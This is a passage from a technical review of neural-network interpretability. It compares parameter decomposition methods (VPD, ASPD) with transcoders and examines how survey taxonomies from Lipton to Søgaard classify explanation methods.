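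By this definition, "x₂ exceeds 3" is a feature of the two-neuron network because it activates the mechanism made up of c, d and v. "2x₁ − x₂ exceeds 10" is not a feature, because no part of the network switches on at 10, even though we can tell from h₁ whether it is true. Sharkey concludes that computations are more fundamental than representations.

Adam Shai replied by rewriting Sharkey's argument with activations in place of parameters. If a mechanism is a circuit of directions in activation space, activation methods can define features through mechanisms too. Shai added that researchers often assume a representation must play a part in the computation, which is why they test features by intervening on them. Sharkey accepted that parameter decomposition keeps most of the earlier ideas, though he expects it to make terms such as "feature" and "circuit" less confusing. Shai's reply shows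 that defining features through mechanisms favours whichever method finds the network's real mechanisms, whether it uses parameters or activations.

Sharkey also argued that parameter decomposition cannot miss a mechanism, because the components add up to the network's parameters, and that at worst some components will be more complicated than necessary. One reader asked what would happen if two unrelated mechanisms both needed the full value of the same weight. If the weight is 2, two components that each hold 2 add up to 4 instead of 2. The method might have to merge the two mechanisms, and with enough overlaps it could end up with the whole network as one component. Another reader expected researchers to explain many small components and be left with a large one they could not explain. That would be little better than the error an autoencoder leaves. VPD has a remainder of this kind, Δ,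 but it is small enough that leaving it out barely changes the loss.

Another objection was that VPD relies on components that matter for only a few tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues answered that VPD had also found the two subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens, and that these subcomponents are active almost everywhere. They conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the network used all of them at every position. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders have a similar weakness because they favour features that are usually inactive.

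### What transcoder features match inside the network

If the objection about functional form is right, a transcoder's features don't have to match anything in the layer it imitates. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this on 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both closely matched those of the same neuron.

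In the later layers of the Gemma models, such features made up 5.9% of the dictionary in the 1-billion-parameter model and 37.1% in the 27-billion-parameter one. They were active far more often than other features, and accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of all feature activations in these two models. They were much rarer in early layers. The objection fails for these features because they describe neurons that do part of the computing.

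The other features had a weaker connection to the network. The researchers compared each transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in input change the output, with the original layer's, and found that most of the agreement came from the neuron features. The other features also varied more between training runs and had moved less from their random starting values.

Neurons can be a better substitute for a layer than a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons on each token and trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. With this substitute, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, although the layer's activations were reproduced less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reproduces therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

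However, transcoders can pick out concepts that no single neuron represents. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text where each was most active. The transcoder feature was active on the phrase itself for 75.6% of the phrases, compared with close to zero for the neurons. Someone who wants to know what information the activations contain may therefore still prefer the transcoder, even if the network has no separate unit for that information.

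### VPD and transcoders on the same model

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD on their four-layer model with per-layer transcoders, which each imitate one MLP layer, and cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts.

A fair count is hard to define, because VPD splits two matrices in each MLP layer while one cross-layer feature can affect several layers. The researchers therefore counted in three ways:

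- active parts per weight matrix or transcoder;
- active parts needed to reconstruct one layer's output;
- the total number of parameters in the active parts.

VPD had the lower loss for a given level of sparsity under all three. But VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output, whereas the transcoders were trained to imitate each layer's activations. The test also measured the final output, so it favoured VPD.

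The researchers then trained transcoders on the final output as well. They had to decide whether each transcoder should receive the original model's activations or the activations that earlier transcoders had already altered. They tried both, and also trained transcoders by replacing one layer at a time. These are the increases in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD:

| Method and training | Tested as in training | Tested differently |
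|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, on original activations |
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, on altered activations |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four layers replaced |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

When the objectives are matched, VPD loses its clear lead, and the best transcoders beat it under the conditions they were trained for. Under other conditions, the transcoders do far worse, while VPD's performance hardly changes. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the transcoders had partly learned to correct for each other's errors instead of imitating the layers. This supports the objection Bushnaq and colleagues raise, since an accurate copy of a layer should work whatever the other layers are doing.

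The support is strongest for transcoders trained on the final output, which is not the usual way to train them. Transcoders trained one layer at a time held up better. VPD also had an advantage in this test because its training uses random and adversarial masks, which expose it to many partly altered versions of the network.

The interpretability ratings did not clearly separate the methods. A language model was given several texts on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and had to pick out the odd one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than those trained on the final output. Its score depended on counting a subcomponent as active only if its importance was above 0.1, which raised the score considerably. The researchers justify this cut-off by arguing that smaller values contribute almost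 nothing to the decomposed model's performance.

VPD did much better on feature splitting, in which one broad feature breaks into several narrow ones as the dictionary grows. For example, a feature for the word "it" might split into one for "it" in recipes and another for "it" in legal documents. In the extreme case, a transcoder could have a separate feature for every training example.

When the transcoders' dictionary grew from 4,000 features to 32,000, the number in use grew almost in proportion. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether it had half or four times as many available as in the main experiment. The researchers also compared the directions that features and subcomponents write. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of features had more than one close match in the large one. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the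 largest.

VPD's masks penalise such splitting, just as they penalise a lookup table of the training examples. An ordinary transcoder doesn't have this penalty. A stable number of parts helps anyone who wants an inventory of what a network does, though a user studying one prediction may find a narrow feature more informative than a broad one.

### Combining the two on larger models

Bushnaq and colleagues built VPD, and their comparison covers one small model. Cao and colleagues tested it on larger ones, alongside a rival method of their own called activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). ASPD also splits a weight matrix into rank-one pieces, but it uses the features of an autoencoder to decide when each piece is active. For an input x to the matrix, the output is

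ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

where v_c and u_c are again the directions that a piece reads and writes. The switch g_c is 1 when the matching feature is active and 0 otherwise. Every piece therefore comes with an activation feature that helps to say what it is about.

In GPT-2 small, for example, one piece in the eighth layer reads features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox. It interacts strongly with a second piece, which writes features for news in general. The explanation includes both the information and the weights that transform it.

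Cao and colleagues point out that a transcoder fits the same formula. Each of its features reads one direction and writes another, so each is a rank-one piece that can switch on or off. A transcoder uses the same direction to determine when a feature is active and what it reads, whereas ASPD can learn a separate direction for each. The shared formula makes the two approaches more alike, but it does not fully answer the objection about functional form. Neither method requires its pieces to add up to the original matrix.

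The researchers decomposed one matrix in each of three models, with an average of 32 active pieces per token. They then ran an intruder test like the one above, in which guessing scores 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with a loss on the matrix's own output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

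VPD was at or near chance on the two larger models, even when counting only importances above 0.1. Cao and colleagues suggest that its training signal, which comes from the final output, has to pass through too many layers. But rewarding VPD for reproducing the matrix's own output helped only a little, so the number of layers is probably not the whole explanation.

They also removed pieces from the weights to test whether the effect was limited to a chosen activation feature. On Qwen-3-8B, removing ASPD's pieces was 6.7 times as targeted as removing random ones. The ratio was 2.5 for the transcoder and 0.9 for VPD.

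These results are a serious problem for the claim that VPD is nearly ready for large models, but the comparison is biased. Cao and colleagues designed ASPD, and the editing test measures success in the features of a sparse autoencoder, which favors methods that learn from activations. ASPD also omits the losses that make VPD's components withstand ablation in many combinations. Cao and colleagues found that these losses had mixed or harmful effects on their measures, but without them ASPD could learn narrow pieces that reproduce the right outputs but match no mechanism in the network.

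## How multidimensional taxonomies sorted earlier methods

LIME and VPD differ in the units they use, the inputs they cover, and the access they need. A LIME explanation scores words or image patches for a single prediction and needs no access to the weights. VPD splits the weights into subcomponents, is meant to cover every input, and needs full access to the network. Because methods can differ in several ways at once, surveys tend to sort them along several dimensions, and the units of explanation are at most one of these.

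Chakraborty, Tomsett and colleagues (2017) wanted neural networks that people could trust in critical tasks such as medical diagnosis. In *Interpretability of Deep Learning Models*, they argue that interpretability needs many dimensions because people differ in how much they understand, and that an interpretation can use either "low-level network parameters" or the input features that the model relies on. They sorted earlier work on deep networks along these dimensions to look for gaps.

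Other surveys rarely contrast parameters with input features so directly, but they still have to classify both, and they do so in very different ways.

### Parts of a model and units of an explanation

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divides the field into transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. A post hoc explanation gives other useful information about a trained model, often without showing how it works. Transparency has three levels:

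- Simulatability: a person can step through the whole model, from input to prediction, in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, and can prove, for example, that it will arrive at a unique solution.

This taxonomy puts parameters and input features together, under decomposability. In a linear model, a parameter gives the strength of the association between one feature and the prediction, and this description makes sense only if the feature means something. Lipton therefore doesn't count models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs as decomposable. The two-neuron network is an extreme case. Anyone can calculate its output by hand, so it is simulatable. But x₁ and x₂ stand for nothing in the world, so none of its weights has an intuitive explanation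 and the network is not decomposable.

Even a readable weight can mislead. Lipton describes a linear model that predicts flu risk. Doctors may vaccinate vulnerable people more often, so the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Heatmaps count as post hoc explanations, so the main division puts most methods that explain by input features on one side and the parameters on the other. Lipton calls this division useful but not absolute, since some post hoc techniques are meant to identify which parameters matter. The filter scores of Levin and colleagues are a later example, because they describe the parameters of a network that has already been trained.

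Lipton sorted ideas of interpretability more than methods, partly to question the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with many features can be harder to follow than a small network. Later surveys kept the three levels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) repeats the list of input, parameter and calculation, but treats the levels as nested, so every simulatable model must also be decomposable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the levels to choose models to compare. It counts shallow decision trees and short mathematical formulas as simulatable, and lists both input features and weights as components that people should be able to analyse separately.

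Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, start from the explanation instead of the model. They call its basic units "cognitive chunks" and suggest that explanations differ in five ways:

- what form the chunks take;
- how many there are;
- whether they are organised, for example into rules or hierarchies;
- how they combine, for example by simple addition;
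- how the explanation expresses uncertainty.

A chunk can be a raw feature, a derived feature such as "chair" for a collection of pixels, or a prototype, which is a typical example. The form and number of chunks depend on each other, because one prototype can hold far more information than one feature. Doshi-Velez and Kim do not mention weights as a possible form, though their definition would allow them. They also say that people's chunks depend on their expertise. A clinician, for example, may group autism and ADHD as developmental diseases, but few people have such a concept for a number in a weight matrix.

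Tasks vary along several dimensions too. The user may need a global or a local explanation, may have seconds or days to study it, and may or may not be an expert. Tasks also differ in what the designers failed to specify, which could be the inputs, the costs of errors or the internal structure of the model. This last dimension might include parameters, as something the user is worried about.

Doshi-Velez and Kim present all of these dimensions as hypotheses and propose discovering the real ones from data. They imagine a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. One cell might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Matrix factorization could then find a few factors that explain which methods work on which tasks, much as a recommender system predicts which films a viewer will like. Filling the table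 would be expensive because each cell would need its own study in a real application, so they suggest first testing the hypothetical dimensions in cheaper experiments on simulated tasks.

One taxonomy sorts ways of evaluating explanations instead of methods for producing them. Researchers can test explanations with real users on real tasks, with people on simplified tasks, or without people, by measuring a stand-in such as the number of features used. This taxonomy complements a taxonomy of methods, but it does not distinguish an explanation made of weights from one made of words.

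### Problems, traces and data structures

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, did sort methods, and not only those for neural networks. They used four dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples |
|---|---|
| The problem | Explaining a whole model, explaining one outcome, inspecting a model, designing a transparent model |
| The "explanator" | Decision trees, rules, saliency masks |
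| The type of black box | Neural networks, ensembles of decision trees |
| The data | The kind of input that the model receives |

The survey is meant as a catalogue in which researchers can look up methods by the problem, the type of model and the kind of explanation they want. Guidotti and colleagues thought the field needed one because its communities meant different things by "explanation". In their account, machine learning researchers mostly described how black boxes work, while data mining researchers wanted to explain decisions even without understanding the system that made them.

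This is close to the difference between mechanistic and functional understanding, but Guidotti and colleagues do not include a dimension for the parameters. They define an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker that is both an accurate stand-in for the decision maker and comprehensible. They recognise decision trees, rules and linear models as comprehensible. Trees and rules state conditions on the input features, and a linear model has one weight per feature, so their explanations are mostly in terms of the input. The data dimension also sorts the inputs by kind.

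*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) went further by reorganizing the taxonomy around data type.

Guidotti and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation is local or global, how much time the user has, and how expert the user is. Most of the works they reviewed did not say explicitly whether their explanations were local or global. Only a few considered the user's expertise, and none included real experiments on how long people needed to understand an explanation. Some instead measured the explanation's size, for example by the depth of a tree or the number of rules.

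Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, concentrated on deep networks and used three classes:

| Class | What it covers | Methods they sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | Why a particular input leads to a particular output | Proxy models, decision trees, salience maps, rule extraction |
| Representation | What information the network contains | The roles of layers, neurons and vectors |
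| Explanation-producing | Networks designed to be easier to explain | Attention, disentangled representations, scripted conversations |

Gilpin and colleagues compare an explanation of processing to a program's execution trace, a record of the steps it took on one run, and an explanation of representation to the program's data structures. Heatmaps over input features belong to processing, and concept activation vectors belong to representation. A program also has instructions, which correspond to the parameters in Olah's comparison, but Gilpin and colleagues have no class for them.

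Gilpin and colleagues weigh interpretability against completeness. In their terms, an explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. (For Sundararajan and colleagues, completeness meant that the scores add up to the change in output.) Revealing all of a network's operations and parameters always gives a perfectly complete explanation. But the image classifier ResNet has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations on a single image, so nobody could read such an explanation.

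On this view, the parameters are at one end of a scale, complete but unreadable, and researchers have to simplify from there. Gilpin and colleagues want methods that let users move along the scale to get more detail. They consider it unethical to win trust with a simplified description whose limits people cannot understand. The scale does not easily accommodate an explanation that is both simple and made of parameters, which is what parameter decomposition is meant to provide.

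The representation class had the fewest methods. Gilpin and colleagues suspect that this is because such explanations are hard to evaluate. User studies are not always suitable, and it is difficult to show that adding or removing a representation improves performance. Their table of methods by class also lists "human evaluation" as a kind of explanation-producing system, although it is a way of testing one.

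### Three dimensions and 24 cells

Zhang and colleagues thought that the earlier surveys conflated separate questions. Guidotti and colleagues had put decision trees and activation maximization (feature visualization) in the same category, although a decision tree is a kind of explanation and activation maximization is a way of producing one. Gilpin and colleagues had classed both LIME and rule extraction as proxies, although LIME explains single predictions and rule extraction usually explains the whole network. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted methods for neural networks along three dimensions that can vary independently.

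One dimension is whether a method is passive or active. A passive method explains a network after training (post hoc), while an active method changes the network's architecture or training, most often by adding a penalty to the loss. The two categories are unordered.

Another dimension is the type of explanation, which has four values. From the least to the most explanatory power, they are:

1. Examples: the method shows training cases that are similar to the input or that influenced the prediction.
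2. Attribution: the method gives credit or blame to the input features.
3. Hidden semantics: the method says what certain neurons or layers respond to.
4. Rules: the method produces if-then statements or a decision tree.

The order depends on how much an explanation leaves the reader to infer. A rule gives both a condition and a result. A heatmap is only a mask over an image, so the viewer has to infer that the network chose its label because of the bright region. An example requires even more inference, since the viewer must work out how the old case resembles the new one. The meaning of a neuron explains part of the network but does not by itself explain the prediction.

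The remaining dimension orders explanations from local through semi-local to global by the range of inputs they cover. In the two-neuron network, "y = 9 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1" is local because it covers a single input. The rule "if 2x₁ exceeds x₂ and x₂ is at most 3, then y = 6x₁ − 3x₂" is semi-local because it covers a region of inputs. Four such rules, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons, cover every input and give a global explanation.

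Zhang and colleagues class integrated gradients as semi-local because its scores explain an input relative to a chosen baseline. For the input (0, 4), x₂ scored −1 with a baseline of (0, 0). Changing only the baseline to (0, 5), where the output is −2, changes the score to +1, because moving from the baseline to the input lowers x₂ by 1 and raises the output by 1.

Classifying methods as passive or active, by four types of explanation and by three ranges gives 24 categories. LIME is passive and local, and it gives attributions. Tree regularization trains the network to behave like a small decision tree, so it is active and global, and it gives rules. Testing with concept activation vectors is also passive and gives attributions, but it is global because it scores the general effect of a concept such as stripes.

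One method can occupy several cells. Zhang and colleagues put a "feature selector", which learns to pick out the most informative features, under local, semi-local and global attribution. They list MAME as both semi-local and global because it combines explanations of single predictions into a tree that ends with an explanation of the whole network. A paper can also appear in several cells because it contains more than one method. Simonyan and colleagues' paper is under local attribution for its gradient maps and under global hidden semantics for its images generated to maximize a class's score.

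The ordered dimensions allow Zhang and colleagues to plot the literature in three dimensions and look for dense and sparse regions. Counting the papers they list in each cell gives these numbers, with some papers in more than one cell:

| Approach and type of explanation | Local | Semi-local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, rules | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Passive, hidden semantics | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Passive, attribution | 14 | 5 | 6 |
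| Passive, examples | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Active, rules | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Active, hidden semantics | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Active, attribution | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Active, examples | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The most crowded cell is passive local attribution, which includes LIME, Shapley values and most gradient methods. Ten of the 24 cells are empty, and the active cells hold only eight papers in total. Zhang and colleagues call active methods underexplored, although they saw more of them appearing. Passive methods are easy to apply to existing networks, while active methods must be compatible with the network's design and training but let researchers build in knowledge of the subject.

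A cell in a taxonomy can contain many papers without being an active area of research. Most of the papers on global rules date from the early years of neural network research, and their methods were usually tested only on small datasets, such as measurements of iris flowers. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a single decision tree can faithfully match a modern deep network, and note that newer work on rules has turned to local and semi-local explanations.

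A cell can also be empty even though a suitable method existed. Nobody had proposed a method specifically for local hidden semantics, but researchers could apply many local attribution methods to a hidden neuron instead of the output. The cell for passive global examples is empty partly because the survey covers only work on deep networks, which leaves out an existing general technique for choosing representative examples. The counts therefore show fairly well where researchers had been working by 2021, but less reliably what was left to invent.

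### Weights as a means to other explanations

Zhang and colleagues sort methods by the type of explanation they produce. Many of the methods they discuss use weights, but "weights" is not one of their four types. For example, they group two kinds of rule extraction together because both produce rules. Decompositional methods derive rules from the network's connections. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box, and use it only to label examples from which an ordinary learning algorithm builds rules or a tree.

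KT, an early decompositional method, works with inputs that are either true or false. Suppose a neuron is active when

3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ > 2

where each input is 1 if true and 0 if false. KT separates the inputs with positive weights, x₁ and x₂, from those with negative weights, here only x₃. It then looks for combinations of positive inputs that are enough to activate the neuron when nothing opposes them. On its own, x₁ contributes 3, which is enough. If x₃ is also true, the total falls to 1 and the neuron is inactive, so x₃ has to be false. The result is

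If x₁ is true and x₃ is false, then the neuron is active.

For this neuron, the rule is exact, and x₂ never affects the output. In a network with several layers, KT derives rules for one layer at a time and then rewrites them to remove the hidden neurons. Every number in the calculation comes from the weights, but the finished explanation contains only input features. Separating the inputs into positive and negative also reduces the number of combinations to search from roughly 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ for n inputs. That number still grows too fast for large networks, although some versions of the method limit the length of the rules.

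Zhang and colleagues put KT in the same cell as Trepan because both are passive, global methods that produce rules. This grouping is reasonable for someone who will read the rules. But it leaves out that Trepan, a pedagogical method, does not use the network's weights, while KT does. That difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the rules describe the network's own computation.

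Weights have a similar role in active methods. Tree regularization trains a network to resemble a small decision tree by penalizing networks that would require a large one. The length of a tree's branches has no usable gradient, so a second network learns to estimate it from the weights, and training adjusts the weights to lower the estimate. The method uses the weights to make the network interpretable, but the user still sees a tree with conditions on the input features.

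Methods that explain by parameters do not fit the scheme well. The filter scores of Levin and colleagues are passive and local, but Zhang and colleagues define attribution as credit or blame for input features. They might still accept filter scores as attribution, since they also count scores for concepts. VPD is passive and aims to be global. Its closest type is hidden semantics, which covers neurons and layers, although many of VPD's subcomponents span several attention heads. Stretching the categories to include both methods would obscure the fact that their units are parameters.

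*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) makes such stretching easier. It keeps the division into passive and active, which it calls "intent", and adds the dimensions of object, presentation and methodology. It gives each work a set of tags instead of a single place, so a method can have more than one value on the same dimension.

### Sorting by the part of the network

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed more than 300 works and sorted methods first by the part of the network they help to explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks, or latent representations, which are the patterns of activity in the network's layers. Within each of these four classes, they separated intrinsic methods, which work during training, from post hoc methods, which work after it. They put the part of the network first because, for an engineer with a particular goal,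 how a technique works on the network usually matters more than when it is applied.

The class for weights is small. Its intrinsic methods come from continual learning, where the aim is to teach a network new tasks without making it forget old ones. Some of these methods let different weights specialise in different tasks, so that a weight can be described by the task it is used for. However, Räuker and colleagues point out that this research was not designed to make weights easier to interpret.

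The post hoc methods in the class are forms of weight masking. A researcher trains a mask to switch off as many weights as possible while preserving the network's performance on part of the data. The remaining weights are the ones needed for that part of the task. In the two-neuron network, a mask for (2, 1) would keep the parameters of h₁, and a mask for (0, 4) would keep those of h₂. Parameter decomposition gives the same two groups.

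Räuker and colleagues also list hazards, which are properties of networks that can make a method fail. For weights, the hazard is that many hardly matter. Engineers can often remove all but a very small fraction of a network's weights with little or no loss of performance, sometimes after further training. A weight picked at random for interpretation may therefore have almost no function.

The class of methods for neurons is much larger. Researchers can record which inputs activate a neuron, construct inputs that activate it, switch it off, compute its gradients, or train networks whose neurons specialise. The hazards are that some neurons have several unrelated meanings and some do nothing important. The larger size of this class fits Olah's view that the work has to begin with the activations.

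Several methods that examine weights are in classes other than weights. Training a network with sparse weights is classed under subnetworks, because fewer connections make the relations between neurons easier to follow. Circuits are also in this class. Räuker and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy sometimes separates related methods, and that many methods for subnetworks build on methods for weights or neurons. A parameter component that spans several layers would be similarly hard to classify, since it consists of weights but functions as a subnetwork.

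Räuker and colleagues' survey excludes methods that attribute a prediction to its inputs, though they say that this does not make those methods less valuable. It includes gradient methods that score internal neurons. The distinction between input features and network internals therefore determines what the survey covers, and cannot be one of the dimensions it uses to sort methods. The survey is a good guide for someone who has already decided to look inside a network, but it cannot help someone decide whether to do so.

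### Technique, purpose and access

*Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2022) is a guide for newcomers that covers only foundational methods, meaning those that are frequently used or that later work builds on. It describes three "dimensions". Visualization methods highlight the parts of an input that strongly influence the output. Distillation methods train a simpler model to imitate the network. Intrinsic methods use networks that produce an explanation along with their output.

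In practice, these dimensions work like classes, because each method appears under only one of them. Integrated gradients and occlusion are under visualization, LIME and SHAP are under distillation, and attention mechanisms are under intrinsic methods. This groups methods by technique rather than by the kind of explanation they produce. Integrated gradients and LIME are in different groups, although both score each input feature, and Han and colleagues showed in the same year that both fit a linear model to the network around one input.

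The guide by Ras and colleagues focuses mostly on input features. It distinguishes explanations of a network's predictions from explanations of its training and of how well it generalizes. Most explanations are of predictions, and these usually refer to the input. They also tend to resemble the data, with heatmaps for images, highlighted words for text and rules for tables. The guide gives parameters limited attention. Even feature visualization, which examines units inside the network, describes them with an image.

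Users may care less about technique than about purpose. Someone might want to predict how a model will behave in new situations, check that it has a certain property, improve its performance or find a bug. A company might also want to persuade an auditor that its model is sound. Persuasion is a risky aim because an attractive picture can convince people without representing the model accurately. These purposes do not correspond neatly to parameters or inputs, since an engineer looking for a bug may start with a heatmap of the input and then examine one of the model's filters.

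Methods also differ in how much work they leave to people. An automatic verifier can do nearly all the work of proving a property, but a person still has to choose the property. Feature visualization produces an image, and a person has to interpret it and decide what to do about it. A list of weights usually leaves even more work to the reader, while a rule leaves less. This dimension therefore partly overlaps with explanatory power, which Zhang and colleagues used to order their types of explanation.

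The level of access is the dimension most easily confused with the terms of an explanation. A researcher may have the training data and the full training history, only the finished network, or only examples of its behaviour. LIME needs only the network's outputs and explains them by input features. A gradient map also explains by input features, but computing the gradient exactly requires the weights. The filter scores of Levin and colleagues require the weights and explain by them. The remaining combination, explaining by parameters from outputs alone, faces a basic obstacle because networks with different parameters can give the same outputs.

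## Where the taxonomies contradict each other, and proposed repairs

Different surveys may classify the same method differently. In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2022) examined ten taxonomies published between 2018 and 2021, including those of Guidotti et al. and Zhang et al., and found faults in all ten. Six methods appeared in more than one survey, and the surveys classified four of them differently: LIME, concept activation vectors, influence functions (which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction) and layer-wise relevance propagation, a decomposition method.

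One small disagreement is over LIME, which most of the surveys class as local but Das et al. (2020) class as both local and global, presumably because users can combine its explanations of many predictions. The disagreement over integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, another method that uses a baseline input, is harder to excuse. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers and found two that sort these methods in opposite ways. McDermid et al. (2021) call integrated gradients gradient-based and DeepLIFT perturbation-based. Samek and Müller (2019) put integrated gradients under perturbations and DeepLIFT with the methods that exploit a network's structure, for which gradients are the standard example. Integrated gradients fits both the gradient and perturbation labels because it computes gradients at altered copies of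 the input.

Speith largely accepts such differences, since developers, users and newcomers need different overviews. However, many taxonomies wrongly present their categories as mutually exclusive. For example, four of the papers use the categories "simplification", "feature relevance", "visual" and "local", and LIME plausibly belongs in all four categories. Speith proposes a combined taxonomy that treats how a method works, what it produces and the format of its output as separate dimensions. He also proposes a database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among them.

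### Mixed questions

Søgaard looks for three faults in a taxonomy. It is incomplete if some methods fit none of its categories, redundant if one dimension determines another, and inconsistent if it mixes different questions, so that a method can belong in several categories.

Kotonya and Toni (2020) sort explanations into attention-based explanations, rule discovery and summarisation. Rules derived from attention weights fit two of these categories, because "attention-based" refers to a part of the model while the other two labels refer to the form of the explanation. Methods that interpret the gates of a recurrent network fit none of the three. Carvalho et al. (2019) distinguish intrinsic from post hoc methods and also in-model from post-model methods, which is the same division under different names.

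Søgaard also objects to the division between intrinsic and post hoc methods, which most of the surveys share. "Post hoc" means after the prediction when a method explains one prediction, but after training when a method fits something new to the network. Defining it as after training in every case can remove that ambiguity, but some cases remain unclear, such as a classifier trained on a network's activations during the last round of the network's own training.

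His criticism of Zhang and colleagues matters most for the choice between inputs and parameters. Two of their four types of explanation, examples and rules, are forms an explanation can take, but a third, hidden semantics, concerns the part of the network being explained. The same result can therefore fit two of the types. For example, h₁ in the two-neuron network has an activation of 3 at the input (2, 1), and gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of −1 for that activation. These scores are an attribution to input features, and they also describe what a hidden neuron responds to.

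The empty cell for local hidden semantics in Zhang and colleagues' survey seems to result from this, since they classify the methods that could fill it as attribution.

Zhang and colleagues could reply that they sort types of statement, and that "this neuron detects wheels" is a different type from a list of scores. Their ranking by explanatory power makes sense on that reading, but their list of types would then be too short, because explanations can also consist of concepts, free text or visualisations. Søgaard's challenge to name a passive method that doesn't give local explanations is a weaker objection, because the survey has 28 entries for passive global methods, including KT and Trepan.

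### Local or global, forward or backward

Søgaard's replacement ignores the form of the explanation and sorts methods by what they do. He treats a method as a function M(w, S) of a model w and a sample of inputs S, built from three types of operation:

- Forward functions run the model on the inputs, or on altered versions of them.
- Backward functions pass gradients or relevance scores back through the model.
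- Inductive functions fit new parameters v by minimising a loss over the model and the sample.

A method is global if and only if it includes at least one inductive function, and otherwise it is local. It is backward if it includes a backward function, and otherwise forward. Some of his placements are:

| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Attention weights, LIME, influence functions | Gradients, integrated gradients, relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |
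| Global | Classifiers trained on activations, concept activation vectors, removal of attention heads | Sparse coding, networks with binary weights, pruning followed by retraining |

"Local" and "global" have an unusual meaning here. A concept activation vector counts as global even when applied to a single photograph, because researchers must first fit it to a representative set of examples. Averaging gradients over 25,000 film reviews still leaves them local.

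Some placements in the table do not follow from the definitions. LIME fits a linear model, and Søgaard lists linear approximation among the inductive functions, so LIME should be global. According to Zihao Zhang's 2023 review of Søgaard's book *Explainable Natural Language Processing*, the book instead defines a method as global if its explanations rely on a representative sample. LIME needs only altered copies of one input, so this definition makes it local, as Søgaard intended. Influence functions are a harder case because they use gradients of the loss, which should make them backward. Søgaard also says that explanations by training examples are necessarily local, but he lists TracIn, which gives such explanations, as global.

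Still, the scheme has been useful. The book further divides forward methods by whether they use intermediate values, continuous outputs or discrete outputs, and sorts 32 kinds of method into the resulting eight classes. Chrysostomou (2022), in another review of *Explainable Natural Language Processing*, says the book shows that two methods developed at about the same time were the same. Finding such duplicates is one of the main reasons Søgaard gives for having a taxonomy.

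### Testing the observations

One of Søgaard's general conclusions about classes of methods is that local backward methods always give attributions to the input. He argues that a local method does not modify the weights, so it has to explain in terms of inputs and outputs. Since a backward pass produces no new outputs, he says, only the inputs are left. He calls this an empirical observation, not a formal proof.

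Parameter-space saliency, the filter-scoring method of Levin and colleagues, is a counterexample. Computing a raw score requires one image, its label and a backward pass, with nothing to fit. The method is therefore local and backward, but it scores parameters. The argument fails because a method can measure how the loss would respond to a change in the weights without making that change.

The observation could be defended on the grounds that Levin and colleagues standardise their scores over a validation set, which might make the full method global, but the raw scores are already an explanation. The observation would be true if scores for parameters also counted as attributions, but then it would no longer rule out explanations by parameters.

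Søgaard also concludes that only forward methods can analyse a single input layer by layer, since backward methods give scores only for the input. This conclusion fails for the same reason. Levin and colleagues compared images by their filter scores in VGG-19, an image classifier, using the early layers and the deeper layers separately. Images with similar early-layer scores shared basic properties such as their mix of colours, while those with similar deeper-layer scores had more abstract similarities.

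Søgaard's definition implies that local methods cannot be unfaithful. It counts a method as faithful if whatever the method fits to the model matches the model without error. Local methods fit nothing, so they have no such error. They only read off a quantity, which people may then misinterpret.

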